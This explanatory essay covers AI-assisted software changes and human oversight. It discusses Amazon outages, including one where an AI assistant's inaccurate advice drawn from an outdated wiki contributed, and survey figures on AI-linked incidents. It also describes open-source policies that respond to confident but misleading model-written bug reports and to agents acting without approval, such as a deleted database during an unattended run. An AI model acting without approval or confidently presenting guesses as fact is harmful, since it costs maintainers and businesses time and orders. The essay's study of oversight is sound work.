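Amazon's online store had more failures the following March. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes two of them. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Its AI assistant, Q, was partly responsible. On March 5, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in an outage after someone changed the live system without formal documentation and approval. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the outage kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours.

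The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents that began in the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting. The two versions alone don't show whether the deletion hid an embarrassing finding or corrected a mistaken draft.

Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says even this incident had a cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's mistake spread too far. But the wrong advice still played a part, and a reviewer looking only for faults in AI-written code could have missed it.

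By these figures, the March 5 outage caused more than 50 times as many lost orders as the one linked to Q. Nobody used the approval process, so it had no chance to catch the fault.

Accounts of the new rules also differ. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon says it has no such requirement. NDTV instead describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems. Under the reset, two people must review each change, engineers must use an internal documentation and approval tool, and an automated system enforces the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction".

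Amazon's denial doesn't rule out the reset. The company said it had not introduced new approval requirements "for engineers working with AI tools", but the reset applies to anyone who changes those systems, whether or not they use AI.

A second reviewer would not have prevented the March 5 outage if the engineer could still have skipped review. A system that blocks unapproved changes would probably do more to prevent that kind of failure than another reviewer would. Extra approvals also take up reviewers' time, and stricter rules may be one reason reviews have slowed at other companies. Quinn points out that Amazon needs people to do this reviewing and has been laying off thousands of them.

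### Why incident counts say little about AI

AI-related incidents look very common in surveys. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Of the 300 senior engineering leaders surveyed at large American and British companies, 81% said they had had a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

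That figure could be just as high if AI-written code were no worse than human code. Suppose half of a company's changes involve AI, and those changes cause incidents at the same rate as the rest. If the company has three incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involves AI is 88%. A more useful survey would compare the incident rates of changes made with and without AI, among changes of similar size and risk.

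The respondents also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their engineers fully understood it. This figure is more relevant to supervision, but the respondents are managers, who may not know what their engineers understand. There is no comparable figure for human-written code that a colleague approved after a quick look.

Routine changes can cause major outages without any known involvement of AI. *When nobody checks the work*, by Roda, describes two from November 2026. Microsoft's office services failed worldwide for about a day after a network change exposed a fault left by an earlier upgrade. The next day, a contractor replaced a router for the Federal Aviation Administration, and the router flooded others in the air traffic control network. The agency stopped all departures in the United States for more than four hours. Existing safeguards failed to detect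 or contain the problem in both cases, and Amazon describes its own incident the same way.

In most of the incidents above, nobody reviewed the agent's action, and none is a clear case of a reviewer reading an agent's diff and approving a serious fault. Reviewers surely do approve serious faults, but those cases are harder to recognize. A deleted database has an obvious cause, while a subtle bug may surface months after the merge, when several people and agents have edited the same code. News reports therefore probably overrepresent dramatic actions during unattended runs relative to faults that pass review.

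### Unrequested contributions to open-source projects

Open-source maintainers have a different problem, because strangers can send them work with almost no effort. Armin Ronacher, who created the Flask web framework, complained in May 2026 about reports filed against Pi, an open-source agent framework. In a passage quoted by Willison, he describes people who have seen a real problem but let a model rewrite their report. The rewritten reports contain guesses about the cause, misleading examples, suggested fixes and long lists of errors that may not matter, all stated confidently.

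Ronacher wants reports cut down to four things: the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened instead, and the exact error or log. The maintainer has to get these facts from the reporter. A maintainer who wants a model's guess about the cause can ask for one themselves, with better knowledge of the code. A longer report that includes such guesses saves the sender a few minutes of writing but takes the maintainer much more time, because they have to check each guess before discarding it.

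Payment can make this worse. The curl project used to pay people who found security holes in its data-transfer program. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports were real vulnerabilities. He stopped the payments at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send poorly researched reports. People who did careful work also lost the reward.

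Other projects have instead set conditions for the submitter. The table gives these conditions as written in the policy documents of the database SQLite, the compiler project LLVM and the Linux kernel.

| Project | Takes agent-written code? | What the submitter must do |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | No | Include a reproducible test case with any agent-written bug report |
| LLVM | Yes | Read and review all of it before asking others to, label substantial AI-generated content, and be able to answer questions about it |
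| Linux kernel | Yes | Review all of it, make sure it meets the license requirements, and sign it off in their own name |

SQLite added its rules for agents in May 2026. Willison noticed that the project soon removed the word "currently" from its statement that it does not accept agentic code. Its developers will still look at a patch that demonstrates a possible fix, but they write the final version themselves. AI-generated bug reports flooded SQLite's forum, so the project moved them to a separate one. Their quality varied, but some were evidently useful, because SQLite's creator, D. Richard Hipp, was resolving issues there with a flurry of code changes.

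Under LLVM's policy, a contribution should also be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. The policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without a person's approval. The Linux kernel's rules forbid agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. A person must add it and take full responsibility for the contribution.

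These conditions differ in how easily a maintainer can enforce them. Anyone can run SQLite's test case and see whether the bug appears. LLVM's reviewers can't directly check whether a contributor has read the code. They can ask about it, but the contributor can pass the question to the agent, much as one author did with review comments at the company Newman and colleagues studied. The kernel's signature has the same weakness, but it identifies someone who has agreed to answer for the code.

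Some maintainers have stopped relying on contributors' promises. In January 2026, the drawing-software project tldraw began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. The following month, GitHub added settings that let any project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. These settings save maintainers from reading careless submissions, but they also block newcomers who would have read and tested every line.
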